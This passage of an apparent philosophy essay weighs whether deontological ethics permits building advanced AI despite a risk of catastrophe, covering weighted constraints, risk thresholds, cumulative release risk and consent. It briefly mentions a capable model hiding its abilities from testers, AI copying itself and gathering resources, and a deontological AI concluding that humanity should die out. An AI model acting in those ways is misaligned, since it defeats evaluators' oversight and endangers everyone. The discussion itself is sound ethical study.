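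The second assumption rules out ignoring small risks. Lazar imagines a firefighter planning a controlled burn who is allowed to disregard any outcome with a probability below 1%. He could divide "the weather turns bad" into many precise combinations of wind and temperature, each less likely than 1%, and disregard them all. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, makes the same objection, that people who ignore improbable events will act differently depending on how they describe the world. A developer could likewise divide a 5% risk into ten ways for a system to fail, each with a probability of 0.5%, and report that each is small enough to ignore.

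Lazar thinks each person has a special reason not to kill, which is stronger than their reason to stop other people from killing. With *w* at 3, you may not kill one person even to prevent two murders. His method therefore differs from the consequentialist view that counts every killing as an especially bad event.

Lazar (2019), in *Deontological Decision Theory and the Grounds of Subjective Permissibility*, distinguishes using probabilities to discount the reasons for and against an act from using them to discount verdicts about whether the act is wrong. Someone who discounts verdicts might choose whichever act has the lowest expected wrongness. This rule could be extremely strict about AI. If it is never wrong to decline to build AI, declining has an expected wrongness of zero, while building has more than zero however small the risk. The lives that AI might save could never offset this.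 The weighted rule discounts reasons instead, so those lives count.

### Whether one number is enough

Lazar doesn't think a single scale can represent everything deontologists believe. They think you may turn a trolley away from ten people and onto two. They also think you may save your son from one trolley rather than ten strangers from another, but not turn a trolley away from your son and onto two strangers. These judgements look inconsistent on a single scale, because if saving ten people outweighs killing two, and saving your son outweighs saving ten, then saving your son should outweigh killing two.

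Lazar's explanation is that a reason can be strong enough to justify an act without being strong enough to require it. For example, saving ten people can justify killing two, but it can't require you to let your son die. He therefore suggests that people may decline the better option if it would demand an unreasonable sacrifice from them. A deontologist who sets *w* at 1.5, below the 1.62 at which the verdict changes, would think building AI is better than not building it. But *w* can settle only whether developers may build AI, not whether they must, so this deontologist could still let a company decline if building demanded too much of its staff. With so many lives at stake, the sacrifice would have to be very large.

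Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects the multiplication. In the kind of deontology he defends, moral rules are about kinds of action, and endangering someone is a different kind of action from killing them, not a fraction of a killing. He says he is such a bad shot that he might be more likely to kill someone by driving them somewhere than by firing a few bullets at them from ten metres away, but only the shooting would count as endangering them. Holding a baby out of a high window for some fresh air also seems wrong in a way that taking a child white-water rafting doesn't, even if the parent has no idea which is riskier.

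These examples show that people don't judge by estimating probabilities. When the danger is unfamiliar, it is less clear how to decide without estimates. One of Tenenbaum's sample rules forbids endangering people's lives except to secure a very significant good. Preventing hundreds of millions of expected deaths is surely a very significant good, so the rule might permit a 5% risk from AI, but it might equally permit a 20% risk. Tenenbaum could reply that the boundaries between kinds of action are vague, and that a tiny difference in risk shouldn't make a forbidden act permissible. That is reasonable, but a regulator still has to know roughly where the boundary is.

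Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, objects that the expected-value approach gives up most of what is distinctive about deontology. If *w* is 10, for instance, you may kill one person to save eleven, and an absolutist would hardly count that as a constraint on killing. But *w* makes people's judgements easier to compare, even if they dislike using it. In the running example, anyone who accepts a 1% risk from AI and rejects a 5% risk is acting as if *w* were between about 1.6 and 8.

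### When everyone is at stake

Many deontologists think constraints give way when enough is at stake. They wouldn't kill one person to save five but might kill one to save a million. This view is called threshold deontology. Even Robert Nozick, a philosopher known for his strict view of individual rights, left open whether people may violate rights to avert a catastrophe. A developer could argue that if constraints ever give way, they must do so when humanity's survival is at stake.

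However, humanity's survival is at risk whether or not developers build AI. In the running example, building it would prevent only 1.62 expected deaths for each one it causes. The driver in Rescue would save five people by killing one, and most people think even that isn't enough to justify the killing.

The case of killing one person to save a million doesn't show whether the total number saved or the ratio of saved to killed matters, because both are enormous. A case that separates them is one where you can save 1,620,000 people only by killing a million others. The total is larger than in the original case, but the ratio is the same as in the running example. People who would kill one to save a million could easily refuse here, and if they do, the ratio must matter to them.

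If the threshold is a ratio, threshold deontology is equivalent to the weighted rule. Someone who would override the constraint only to prevent more than five deaths for each death caused has set *w* at 5, so the highest acceptable risk from AI is again about 1.6%.

An absolute threshold would let the developers impose much more risk. Suppose the constraint disappears whenever at least a million lives can be saved, so that only total deaths matter. The neutral rule would then apply, and developers could impose any risk below about 8.2%. At a risk of 8%, they would cause 640 million expected deaths to prevent about 653 million. It would be strange for a theory to permit this while forbidding you to kill one person to save five.

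The legal philosopher Larry Alexander found another odd result in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000). If you may kill an innocent person to save a thousand people but no fewer, and only 999 are in danger, you could apparently make the killing permissible by putting one more person in danger, because it would then save all thousand.

The ratio is still 1.62 even if, as developers might reply, human extinction is much worse than the deaths of eight billion people because it also ends everything humanity might have gone on to do. A catastrophe caused by AI would end that too, so if extinction is ten times worse than the deaths alone, both the harm caused and the harm prevented become ten times larger. The argument from high stakes works better if the two dangers are unequal. If a catastrophe from AI would kill a tenth of humanity and the background dangers would kill everyone, building AI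 would prevent about 16 deaths for each one it caused, which even a deontologist with a *w* of 10 could accept.

### Two acceptable risks can make an unacceptable one

Deontologists could set a limit on the probability of harm instead of weighing the harm. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asked how small the chance of violating someone's rights must be before imposing it no longer violates them. He considered a limit that would be lower for worse harms, so that an act violates someone's rights if the probability multiplied by the harm exceeds a fixed amount. But the amount is hard to choose. If stealing a penny violates someone's rights, the amount can't be more than the harm of losing a penny, so imposing even a tiny chance of death would violate someone's rights.

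Tarsney tries to derive a limit instead of choosing one. In his example, you want to go to a game this afternoon but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Suppose keeping a promise is better than any amount of fun, and breaking one is worse than any amount of boredom. If the chance that you promised is at least 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level of value you might aim for, and more likely to reach some of them, so going to the game would be irrational. Below 50%, the game gives you a better chance of a really enjoyable afternoon with no promise broken, so this argument no longer rules it out. A limit of 50% would allow developers ten times the risk in the running example. Tarsney accepts that this limit seems far too lenient for the worst wrongs, but he offers it only as a minimum that stricter principles could add to.

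*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) uses two skiers to illustrate a problem that arises wherever the limit is set. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each one only by shooting him. You believe you may kill a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person, and you don't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing. Suppose the limit is a 10% chance of killing someone innocent, and each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent. Each shot is then permissible on its own. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so it seems you may not shoot both.

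Tarsney replies that deontologists should judge each choice separately, which means you may shoot both. Smith and Jackson had asked what happens if you can hit both skiers with a single bullet. Tarsney thinks you still make two choices, even though you pull the trigger once. But if you must either kill both or spare both, you make only one choice, and the 15% risk is too high. So you may kill both with one bullet only if you could also have used two. Tarsney admits that this is very hard to believe.

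The philosophers Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that rights belong to individuals. Each skier has a claim against you, but no further person, "one skier or the other", has a claim against facing a 15% risk. Tenenbaum objects with the case of a virus that will escape from your car if you drive to the shops, then travel around the world until it reaches the one person who isn't immune. Each of seven billion people faces a negligible risk, yet you are almost certain to kill somebody, and you obviously shouldn't go. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random. If nobody may face more than a 10% risk of wrongful death, the soldier may destroy a city of a million innocent people but may not shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent.

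You could instead apply the limit to the total risk from everything you do over time. Huemer objects that a court system would then have to demand more proof with every trial, because each conviction adds to the total chance of punishing someone innocent. If the limit applied to each juror, jurors who had served before would need stronger evidence than newcomers on the same jury.

The weighted rule avoids the problem with the skiers. Under this rule, shooting one is right if saving ten lives outweighs 8% of the wrong of killing an innocent person. If it does, then saving twenty lives outweighs 16% of that wrong, which is the expected wrong of shooting both, so shooting both is also right. Huemer prefers finite weights mainly for this reason.

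### One release after another

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of extinction a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Aaronson thinks that much risk is worth taking for the hope that AI will save people from the many other things that could wipe out humanity.

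We can't tell from his number how much weight he gives to causing deaths. In the running example, a limit of 2% corresponds to a *w* of about 4. But someone who treats all deaths alike would also set a limit of 2% if they thought the background risk was only about 4% and AI would halve it.

Aaronson's limit applies to AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it to each new model, because the risks add up. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one release, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for competitors' releases too. After 35 independent releases at 2% each, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%. Each release would need a risk below about 0.058%, or roughly 1 in 1,700, to keep the total at 2%.

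The reply from individual rights does not work here. The two skiers are different people, but every release endangers the same eight billion people, so each of them would face the full 51% risk.

The calculation depends on the risks from each release being independent. If all the releases rely on one safety method that either works or doesn't, each safe release is some evidence that the method works, so most of the risk may come with the first few and the total could be far below 51%. The total could also be higher than 51%, because later models are more capable and a method that controlled one model may fail on the next.

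Anyone who sets a limit on total risk must also decide whose releases count toward it. If ten companies may each impose a 2% risk, the combined risk is about 18%. If they share a single 2% limit, the first to release a dangerous model may use up all of it, which would reward companies for rushing.

Suppose a company plans 35 releases, each with a 2% chance of catastrophe. The whole plan carries a 51% chance of catastrophe, but before each release the company could truthfully say that it is adding a risk of only 2%, since the earlier dangers are past. *Anton's Game* (Lazar 2016) examines the shortcomings of applying a simple expected-value approach to repeated choices like this. Tenenbaum's answer is that adopting a policy is itself an action, and it can be wrong even if each step would be permissible on its own. In his example, someone brings a dog to an office where one unknown colleague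 is severely allergic. The colleague would be in danger only if stuck in a lift with the dog, so the risk is tiny. Then the dog's owner becomes the lift operator and rides up and down with the dog all day. No single ride is riskier than before, but the risks add up, so bringing the dog every day may no longer be permissible. A company that plans a long series of ever more powerful models is more like the lift operator than like someone making a single trip, so it should count the risk of the whole series before it starts.

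The weighted rule is also stricter on later releases than a fixed limit would be. In the running example, the first successful system reduces background risk from 10% to 2%. A second system can remove at most the remaining two percentage points, so with *w* at 3 its own risk must be below about 0.7% unless it brings some other benefit.

### Numerical limits in practice

Like AI developers, physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, faced the possibility of killing everyone. They worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Häggström describes a report in which three of them concluded that this was very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The project had already set off its first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, in July 1945. The report is dated 1946, so it may not match exactly what the project's leaders knew before the test.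 Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, called for further research, and released it anyway.

The physicist Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, according to the writer Pearl Buck's account of an interview in 1959. The 5% in the running example is nearly 17,000 times that limit.

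Häggström says his limit is far below the current risk from AI, which he puts at well over 10%, but he doesn't give a figure for it. He calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He doesn't treat this as decisive, because philosophers disagree about whether to multiply very small probabilities by very large harms.

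Regulators in other fields have set firm limits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which oversees industrial hazards, says it is unacceptable to impose on members of the public a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year. It also considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if the probability is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If the 5% risk in the running example covers a century, it is about 1 in 2,000 a year. That exceeds both limits, and the accident would kill eight billion people instead of 50.

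However, a chemical plant doesn't make nuclear war or a pandemic less likely, so its regulator can set a limit without considering background risk. A fixed limit for AI could have terrible results if the background risk were high. Suppose the background risk were 60%, and AI would reduce it to 2%. Even with *w* at 3, the weighted rule would then accept a risk from AI of up to about 19%. A regulator who capped the risk from AI at 2% would reject any AI above that limit, leaving everybody facing the 60% background risk.

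Legislators and developers have mostly used other kinds of limit in their rules for AI. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law gives no probability. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, developers define for themselves which risks they will accept, mainly in terms of what their models can do. OpenAI's original framework, as Häggström describes it, rated models from low to critical in four areas, including cybersecurity and the ability to act independently.

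Ratings like these are easier to test than a probability of extinction, but Häggström doubts that they can show the risk is small. Testers can't try every situation a model will encounter, and a capable model might hide its abilities from them. It would also be hard to show that the risk is below a numerical limit. In the project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, the sceptics estimated the risk at 0.12%, far below Aaronson's limit of 2%, while the worried group estimated it at 20%, ten times the limit. The two groups could agree on the limit and still disagree about whether developers had exceeded it. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and that so far they have failed to do so.

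## The objection that the asymmetry would forbid almost everything

If even a small chance of killing someone is a reason against acting, deontologists have to worry about ordinary life as well as AI. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that anyone who accepts both the doing/allowing asymmetry and the harm–benefit asymmetry should try to do as little as possible. This has a precedent in Jainism, whose most devout followers regard sitting motionless until they starve as the ideal death, because it harms no living thing. If MacAskill and Mogensen are right, the principles behind the objection to building AI would also forbid driving to the shops for milk. They think this conclusion is absurd and that deontologists must give something up to avoid it.

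### From buying milk to doing nothing

The argument starts from how easily everyday acts can change who is conceived. About 200 million sperm compete to fertilise an egg, so a delay of a few milliseconds is likely to change which one succeeds, and therefore which child is born. When you drive to the supermarket, you slightly delay or speed up many other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act that alters 700,000 days of people's lives, however slightly, has probably changed who is conceived. One drive may not alter that many days immediately, but small changes to one day carry over into the next.

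A child born because of your trip will affect when other people have children, and the differences multiply with each generation. Some of the new people will kill someone. The average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about 3 in 1,000 accidents are fatal, so roughly one driver in a hundred is involved in a fatal one. Once your trip has led to the birth of 300,000 drivers, it has led to about 3,000 fatal accidents. It has presumably prevented about as many, because the people who would have been born instead would have had accidents at about the same rate.

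MacAskill and Mogensen compare this with their Dice of Fortuna case. A sealed box contains two enchanted dice, and you don't know how many sides they have. You gain $1 if you shake the box. A roll below the average total saves a life, and any other roll kills someone. If the odds are even, a consequentialist would have no objection to shaking the box for the dollar. Most deontologists would refuse, because an equal chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing someone. (With two ordinary dice, the chance of killing would be 21 in 36, so a consequentialist would object too.)

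That verdict needs only the harm–benefit asymmetry, because leaving the box alone puts nobody in danger. But people will die in accidents even if you stay at home, so the argument about everyday life also needs the doing/allowing asymmetry. A death 200 years from now might follow from what you do today, but you have no reason to think it more likely if you go out than if you stay in. Yet it counts *w* times if you go out, because you will have caused it, and only once if you stay in, because you will only have allowed it. The lives you might save by going out don't offset this, since MacAskill and Mogensen think saving people yourself counts for no more than letting them be saved.

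Suppose going out to buy milk causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others. If *w* is 3, so that causing a death counts three times as much as preventing one, the trip needs a further benefit worth 2,000 lives to justify it, and buying milk doesn't provide that. Even rescuing a drowning child might not be a large enough benefit, because the child's descendants will also cause and prevent many deaths. You could seal yourself in a bomb shelter to avoid affecting anyone, but travelling there and stocking it would affect people too.

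Pointing out that each person's risk is tiny does not answer the objection, because the risk is also tiny in Tenenbaum's case of the escaping virus, where driving to the shops is still wrong.

### Attempts to block the argument

The philosopher James Lenman thinks people can normally ignore consequences that even an ideally conscientious person couldn't foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen consider two meanings of "foresee". If it means knowing that the harm will happen, reckless driving would be acceptable. It could instead mean that the harm's probability is above some limit. To test this, they imagine a button that brings you a modest benefit and has a chance just below the limit of killing one person. If you then learned that it might instead kill a million people, you clearly should think again before pressing it. The limit must therefore depend on how bad the harm would be, and the harms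 that follow from everyday acts are enormous. Unruh adds that people can foresee these harms in one sense, because they know that somebody will die, even though they can't know who or when. Similarly, someone who knows only that an unknown chemical will eventually turn poisonous has a reason not to tip it into a well.

Most of the harm also results from the choices of people who aren't born yet, and Quinn suggested that the asymmetry might not cover remote harm that is more directly due to someone else's wrongdoing. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an arms trader whose customer, a dictator, will use the weapons to murder civilians. The trader should refuse to sell, even though a competitor will supply the same weapons. They think the doing/allowing asymmetry explains this, but only if people can do harm through somebody else's choices. The example is an incomplete answer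 because the trader knows what the dictator intends. A developer who sells a system to a known terrorist is in the same position, but a developer whose delivery vans hold up traffic, so that a future murderer is conceived, has no such knowledge.

On Woollard's account, doing harm requires an unbroken chain of substantial facts, and over two centuries the chain would have so many links that at least one would probably fail. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a magician's box containing millions of mechanisms that nobody understands. If you press the button on top, the machinery will run and the person in the middle of the front row will die. You would obviously have killed that person, even though you couldn't confirm that any of the links held. So something must be wrong with the reasoning about weak links, but MacAskill and Mogensen don't claim to know what.

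Another response is that an act harms people only if they would have been better off without it. On this account, your trip can't harm anyone who exists because of it, and eventually that will be everyone. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that many deontologists reject this account of harm. They also argue that the early victims are mostly the other people on the road, who would have existed anyway, and they expect it would take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected existed because of your trip.

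Staying at home may itself be a way of doing harm. In an example of Bennett's, an earthquake throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move. If you lie still, you do more than let her die. Bennett's test seems to count staying at home as doing harm too, because almost nothing else you could do would lead to exactly the same future. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that this may be true of the future as a whole without being true of any event in it. Suppose staying at home leads to three accidents, and every alternative leads to two of the three, with each pair equally common. Each accident would then happen on two-thirds of the alternatives, so by Bennett's test you merely allow each one, even though you make the combination happen.

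They aren't certain that the argument requires sitting still, but they think it would otherwise require something almost as bad, such as following every impulse and never making plans. Unruh doubts that this reply would help deontologists. If everything people can do counts as doing harm, they should presumably do as little harm as possible, which would also be extremely demanding.

The most promising reply is that, for any particular present or future person, your trip is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. It leaves nobody worse off in expectation and you slightly better off, so it might be justifiable to everyone. MacAskill and Mogensen think deontologists can't accept this reply, because of a case from Kamm. A community is considering buying an ambulance with an AI system that prevents it from stopping for a pedestrian if a greater number of patients would die as a result.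 Everyone is equally likely to need the ambulance or to be in its way, so buying it improves everyone's chance of survival. Buying it still seems wrong, for the same reason that driving on seems wrong in Rescue.

### Adding a danger or reshuffling existing ones

Unruh's own solution also depends on people's prospects, but she thinks it can explain what is wrong with the ambulance. Suppose Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it is likely to fall on the traffic. In a second version, a rock is already there, and Ann replaces it with an identical one that will probably fall at a different moment and hit a different car. Her rock may kill someone in either version, but in the second, the drivers were in just as much danger before she arrived. Unruh thinks this greatly weakens the reason against doing harm. She thinks everyday acts are like replacing the rock, because they change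 who dies without raising anyone's risk of dying.

She published a version of this reply in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), which argues that if an act doesn't increase anyone's risk beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. For such acts, *w* is 1. The philosopher William D'Alessandro endorses her reply in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024).

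In another of Unruh's examples, an officer is running an emergency vaccination programme. The vaccine is kept in two stores, and the same proportion of vials in each is contaminated and will cause the disease. The officer uses the second store because it involves slightly less paperwork. Different people will fall ill as a result, but nobody's risk has changed, and the officer seems to have done nothing wrong. The people who fall ill may still have a claim to compensation. Unruh thinks such claims depend on what actually happens (the ex post view), whereas what people may do depends on the risks beforehand (the ex ante view).

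Kamm's ambulance is different because, in Unruh's view, a harm is still a harm even when a benefit makes up for it. She imagines a company whose products raise people's risk of one cancer and lower their risk of another by the same amount. Although people's overall prospects are unchanged, she thinks the company still has a reason not to sell the products, because they raise the risk of the first cancer. The ambulance likewise makes people more likely to be run over but gives them better care once they are injured. Unruh would not object if a community bought an extra ambulance of the ordinary kind and trained its drivers well enough that ambulances caused no more accidents than before.

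Her view also explains why shaking the box in the Dice of Fortuna seems worse than buying milk, although each is as likely to save a life as to end one. Shaking the box creates a way of dying that nobody would face if you left it alone, and Tenenbaum's virus does the same. Even odds therefore excuse an act only if it also leaves people facing the same dangers as before.

### What is left of the case against developers

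A company that builds AI will also delay traffic and change who is born. On Unruh's view, a deontologist can ignore these effects, but not the 5% risk in the running example. Developers can say roughly how the catastrophe might happen, and nobody faces that danger unless somebody builds AI. Because AI would also reduce background risk, it is like the product that causes one cancer and prevents another. The 400 million expected deaths from AI are still multiplied by *w*, and building it is wrong if *w* is above 1.62.

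This depends on treating a catastrophe from AI as a different kind of harm from a nuclear war or a pandemic.

| How harms are grouped | Danger that developers increase | Danger that developers reduce | Verdict if *w* is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All catastrophes together | None | Any catastrophe, from 10% to 6.9% | Build |
| AI separately from background dangers | AI, from 0% to 5% | Background, from 10% to 1.9% | Don't build |

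If all catastrophes count as one kind of danger, the developers don't increase it, so by Unruh's principle *w* falls to 1 and they may build. If the kinds are very narrow, the original problem returns. Nobody is at risk from "a driver conceived because I went to buy milk" until I go, so even that trip would add a new danger. A deontologist needs a way to group dangers that separates AI from pandemics but doesn't separate car accidents by whose trip led to them.

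One reasonable approach is to group harms by how they come about, regardless of who causes them. A misaligned AI system and an engineered virus kill people in different ways, whereas two careless drivers kill in the same way. This rule also fits Unruh's example of the two cancers, so it isn't an exception made for AI.

Some dangers are still hard to classify as either new or a reshuffling of existing ones. AI might provoke a nuclear war, and it might also prevent one. Suppose wars that AI would provoke make up two percentage points of the 5% risk, and AI would prevent more wars than it provoked. The overall risk of nuclear war then falls, so only the other three points count as an added danger. Subtracting the two points from the reduction in background risk lowers it from 8.1 points to 6.1, so building is wrong only if *w* is above about 2. The distinction is therefore somewhat blurred,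 but moving the line slightly changes the required weight only slightly, and doesn't make buying milk wrong or excuse every risk from AI.

Unruh's principle is more permissive when a developer's rival would otherwise build AI with a 7% risk. If the developer's system carries a 5% risk and replaces the rival's, it raises nobody's risk of dying because of AI. But the same reasoning seems to excuse the arms trader, whose customer would buy the weapons elsewhere. Unruh discusses a similar case, in which someone shoots a person whom somebody else was about to shoot. She suspects that killing the victim seems wrong partly because we can never be sure the victim wouldn't have escaped. Similarly, developers can rarely be sure what their rivals would have done.

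### A duty to the distant future

MacAskill and Mogensen suggest another way to avoid paralysis. They weigh an act's immediate benefits against its effects on the whole future. If the act is an attempt to improve the distant future, such as work to prevent a pandemic that could wipe out humanity, its expected benefits might be large enough to justify it. But they write that to avoid paralysis this way, "your every motion must be at the service of posterity," so acts that don't serve that purpose would still be forbidden.

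Few deontologists will want to live like that, and many of them reject consequentialism partly because it demands too much. MacAskill and Mogensen have never found that objection convincing, and they point out that consequentialism makes much the same demand because so many people might live in the future. They cite Bostrom's estimate that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper lists three options for non-consequentialists: staying paralysed, changing their understanding of morality, or joining consequentialists in working for the long-run future.

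A deontologist who chose to work on improving the future would have a much stronger duty to reduce background risk. Deontologists usually think people may leave a danger in place if they didn't create it and removing it would take over their lives. On this view, an engineer who refused to build AI for fear of killing people would have to spend her career preventing pandemics or nuclear war instead. She would lose one of the two protections in Woollard's argument about ownership, the freedom not to use her body to serve other people. She would then disagree with a consequentialist mainly about which means of saving people are acceptable.

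The duty wouldn't necessarily favour building AI. If *w* is 3, a 5% risk from AI is still too high, and a deontologist would look for safer ways to reduce background risk. Suppose arms control and better vaccines could lower background risk from 10% to 6%. The neutral rule's limit for AI would then fall to about 4.1%, so a consequentialist would reject the 5% risk too. If no safer ways were left, the deontologist would have both a very strong duty to remove the background risk and a constraint against creating the AI risk.

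Unruh thinks deontologists can avoid paralysis without accepting such a demanding duty. She suggests that the effects of present actions on future people might create limited duties, mainly for governments and other collective agents, to build a safe and sustainable future. Individuals could then buy milk without having to devote the rest of their lives to posterity.

### Whether it would also be wrong to have children

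Working for humanity's survival raises another difficulty for deontologists. If humanity survives, many more people will be born, and all of them will suffer at times. D'Alessandro argues that a strong harm–benefit asymmetry can make it wrong to have children at all. He worries that a powerful AI system trained to follow deontological rules might conclude that humanity should die out.

In D'Alessandro's argument, having a child both harms and benefits the child, because it helps to cause the pain and pleasure they will feel. If harming people is wrong unless the benefits are far greater, and the good in a typical life is not far greater than the bad, then having children is wrong. The philosopher David Benatar reaches the same conclusion by arguing that most lives are very bad, but D'Alessandro's argument doesn't need that claim. If harms count three times as much as benefits (*w* = 3), it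 would be wrong to have a child whose life contained twice as much good as bad.

Other philosophers, including Seana Shiffrin, have made an argument based on consent. Having a child exposes the child to serious harm, which they can't consent to beforehand. If nobody may impose serious harm on people without their consent, this counts strongly against having children. Staying childless violates nobody's rights, because the children who might have been born don't exist. D'Alessandro suspects that most people who found that their moral theory led to human extinction would take this as strong evidence against that version of the theory.

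Deontologists who object to AI because it harms people, or because nobody agreed to the risk, need to explain why the same objections don't apply to parents. They could say that the harm–benefit asymmetry applies only when an act harms one person to benefit another, as in Rescue. Having a child would then be exempt, because the child experiences both the good and the bad in its own life. But AI would endanger the same people it might save, so this answer would help developers as well as parents. It would also conflict with Unruh's view of the company whose products raise the risk of one cancer and lower the risk of another.

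A better answer may be that developers intrude on people who already have authority over their own bodies, while parents intrude on nobody by conceiving a child. D'Alessandro thinks theories based on self-ownership may avoid at least some of the problems he describes, though he notes that some supporters of these theories oppose having children because they think it exploits the children.

Deontologists could also weaken the asymmetry. D'Alessandro considers counting harms only twice as much as benefits (*w* = 2), which would let people have children whose lives could be expected to contain at least twice as much good as bad. That would still rule out the 5% risk from AI, but it would also permit driving on in Rescue. D'Alessandro warns that the closer harms and benefits come to counting equally, the more the theory looks like consequentialism.

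## Consent to a risk that falls on everyone

A surgeon who cuts open someone's chest and stops the heart would normally be committing a serious crime, but the patient's agreement makes the operation permissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, doctors may not carry out a substantial procedure on a competent adult who hasn't agreed to it, even if it would benefit her and other people. They must respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion even when the transfusion would save her life.

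Bostrom compares developing AI to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. The patient decides whether to have the operation, and the right choice depends partly on how much risk that patient will tolerate. With AI, the developers decide, and most of the people who would face the danger have no say. The comparison therefore leaves out consent, which is what makes surgery permissible. Bostrom may be right that the risk is worth taking, but that doesn't make it permissible to impose it on people who haven't agreed to it.

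In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and thinks the omission suggests an elitist attitude. A more charitable reading is that Bostrom is like a doctor working out whether an operation would be good for the patient before asking for consent. On that reading, his paper could support a recommendation to humanity but not a decision on its behalf.

In his earlier paper, Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but would carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers, who refuse. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked, whereas Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people his company's models might endanger.

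### Patients who cannot answer

If a patient arrives unconscious and bleeding, and nobody knows their wishes, a surgeon may operate on the assumption that they would agree. This is called presumed consent, and it gives AI developers their best reply to the objection that humanity hasn't consented to the risk. Humanity can't give formal consent, and many people will die while they wait for a cure. Most people want to live, so perhaps developers may presume that they would accept the risk.

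But doctors may presume consent only when a patient can't answer, and most adults can say whether they accept the risk from AI. A surgeon may not skip the question with a conscious patient merely because she feels sure of the reply, or presume consent from an unconscious patient who carries a card refusing the treatment. There is also more time to ask than in an emergency ward. On Bostrom's assumptions, a year's delay could do great harm, but building advanced AI takes years anyway, and governments could ask people while the work goes on.

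Research on emergency treatments may be a closer medical parallel. Doctors sometimes test these treatments on patients who can't consent in time, because the field could hardly advance otherwise, and explain the experiment to them afterwards. Advanced AI is also an experiment, but a later explanation would be impossible if it caused a catastrophe that left no survivors.

Some people would certainly consent to the risk from AI. A dying woman might accept a high risk for a chance of a cure, just as she might volunteer for an untested drug. But she can consent only for herself, and AI would impose the risk on her neighbours too. In *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, Asveld (2006) names scale as one of the most prominent differences between the two fields, since medicine typically involves only one patient.

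### A veto for eight billion people

Informed consent requires a patient to understand the main risks, choose freely and be capable of deciding. It gives each patient a veto, which normally holds even if every expert disagrees. If everyone affected by AI had the same veto, a single refusal would stop its development. If only one person in a million refused, that would still be about 8,000 people worldwide.

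In 2006, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described a dilemma for engineering projects. If everyone affected has a veto, hardly any large project can go ahead. If they don't, the process isn't informed consent, because in the words Häggström quotes, it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Hansson concluded that informed consent doesn't work for groups. He also objected that it limits people to accepting or rejecting a finished proposal, when they should be helping to develop the alternatives. A yes-or-no question about superintelligence, for example, would leave out alternatives such as narrower medical systems and slower timetables.

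A veto also affects other people far more with AI than in medicine. A patient who refuses surgery mainly harms herself, but someone who vetoed AI in the running example would leave everybody facing a 10% risk. Even in medicine, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the right to refuse has full force only when refusal doesn't put others in severe danger. Governments may isolate people with a dangerous infection, for instance. But an infected person is a source of danger, whereas someone who refuses AI only declines to be put at risk for other people's benefit. They are more like someone who refuses to donate a kidney, and few people think a government may take a kidney by force.

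The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong discusses a similar problem in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, which examines proposals to deliberately alter the climate to counter climate change, for instance by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. A set of guidelines called the Oxford Principles says that researchers should ideally obtain the prior informed consent of everyone their work affects. Wong sees several obstacles to such explicit consent. Nobody could ask everyone on earth. The effects are so uncertain that it is hard for anyone to be properly informed, and agreement is hardly voluntary when people can't opt out. Future generations will also live with the results and can't be asked. All these obstacles apply to AI as well.

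Wong argues that a decision can be legitimate even if people haven't made it directly, since there are other models of consent. Consent might be implied by people's behaviour, or hypothetical, meaning that people would agree under suitable conditions. He thinks the choice between models depends on a person's political ideals. Someone who believes citizens should take part directly in decisions will want explicit consent, while a supporter of representative democracy may be satisfied if accepted institutions decide.

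He also reports a proposal that geoengineering would be legitimate if political institutions representing everyone affected approved it and respected people's moral rights. No existing institution represents everyone AI might kill. The proposal also doesn't specify what those rights include. If people have a right not to face a 5% risk of death for the sake of others, even a perfectly representative world parliament couldn't legitimately approve AI in the running example.

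Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that consent to solar geoengineering is not absolute, so governments could override a refusal. Applying their view to AI would require saying how great the benefits must be to justify overriding people's refusal, which is much the same problem as deciding how much weight to give harm done.

### Inferring consent from behaviour

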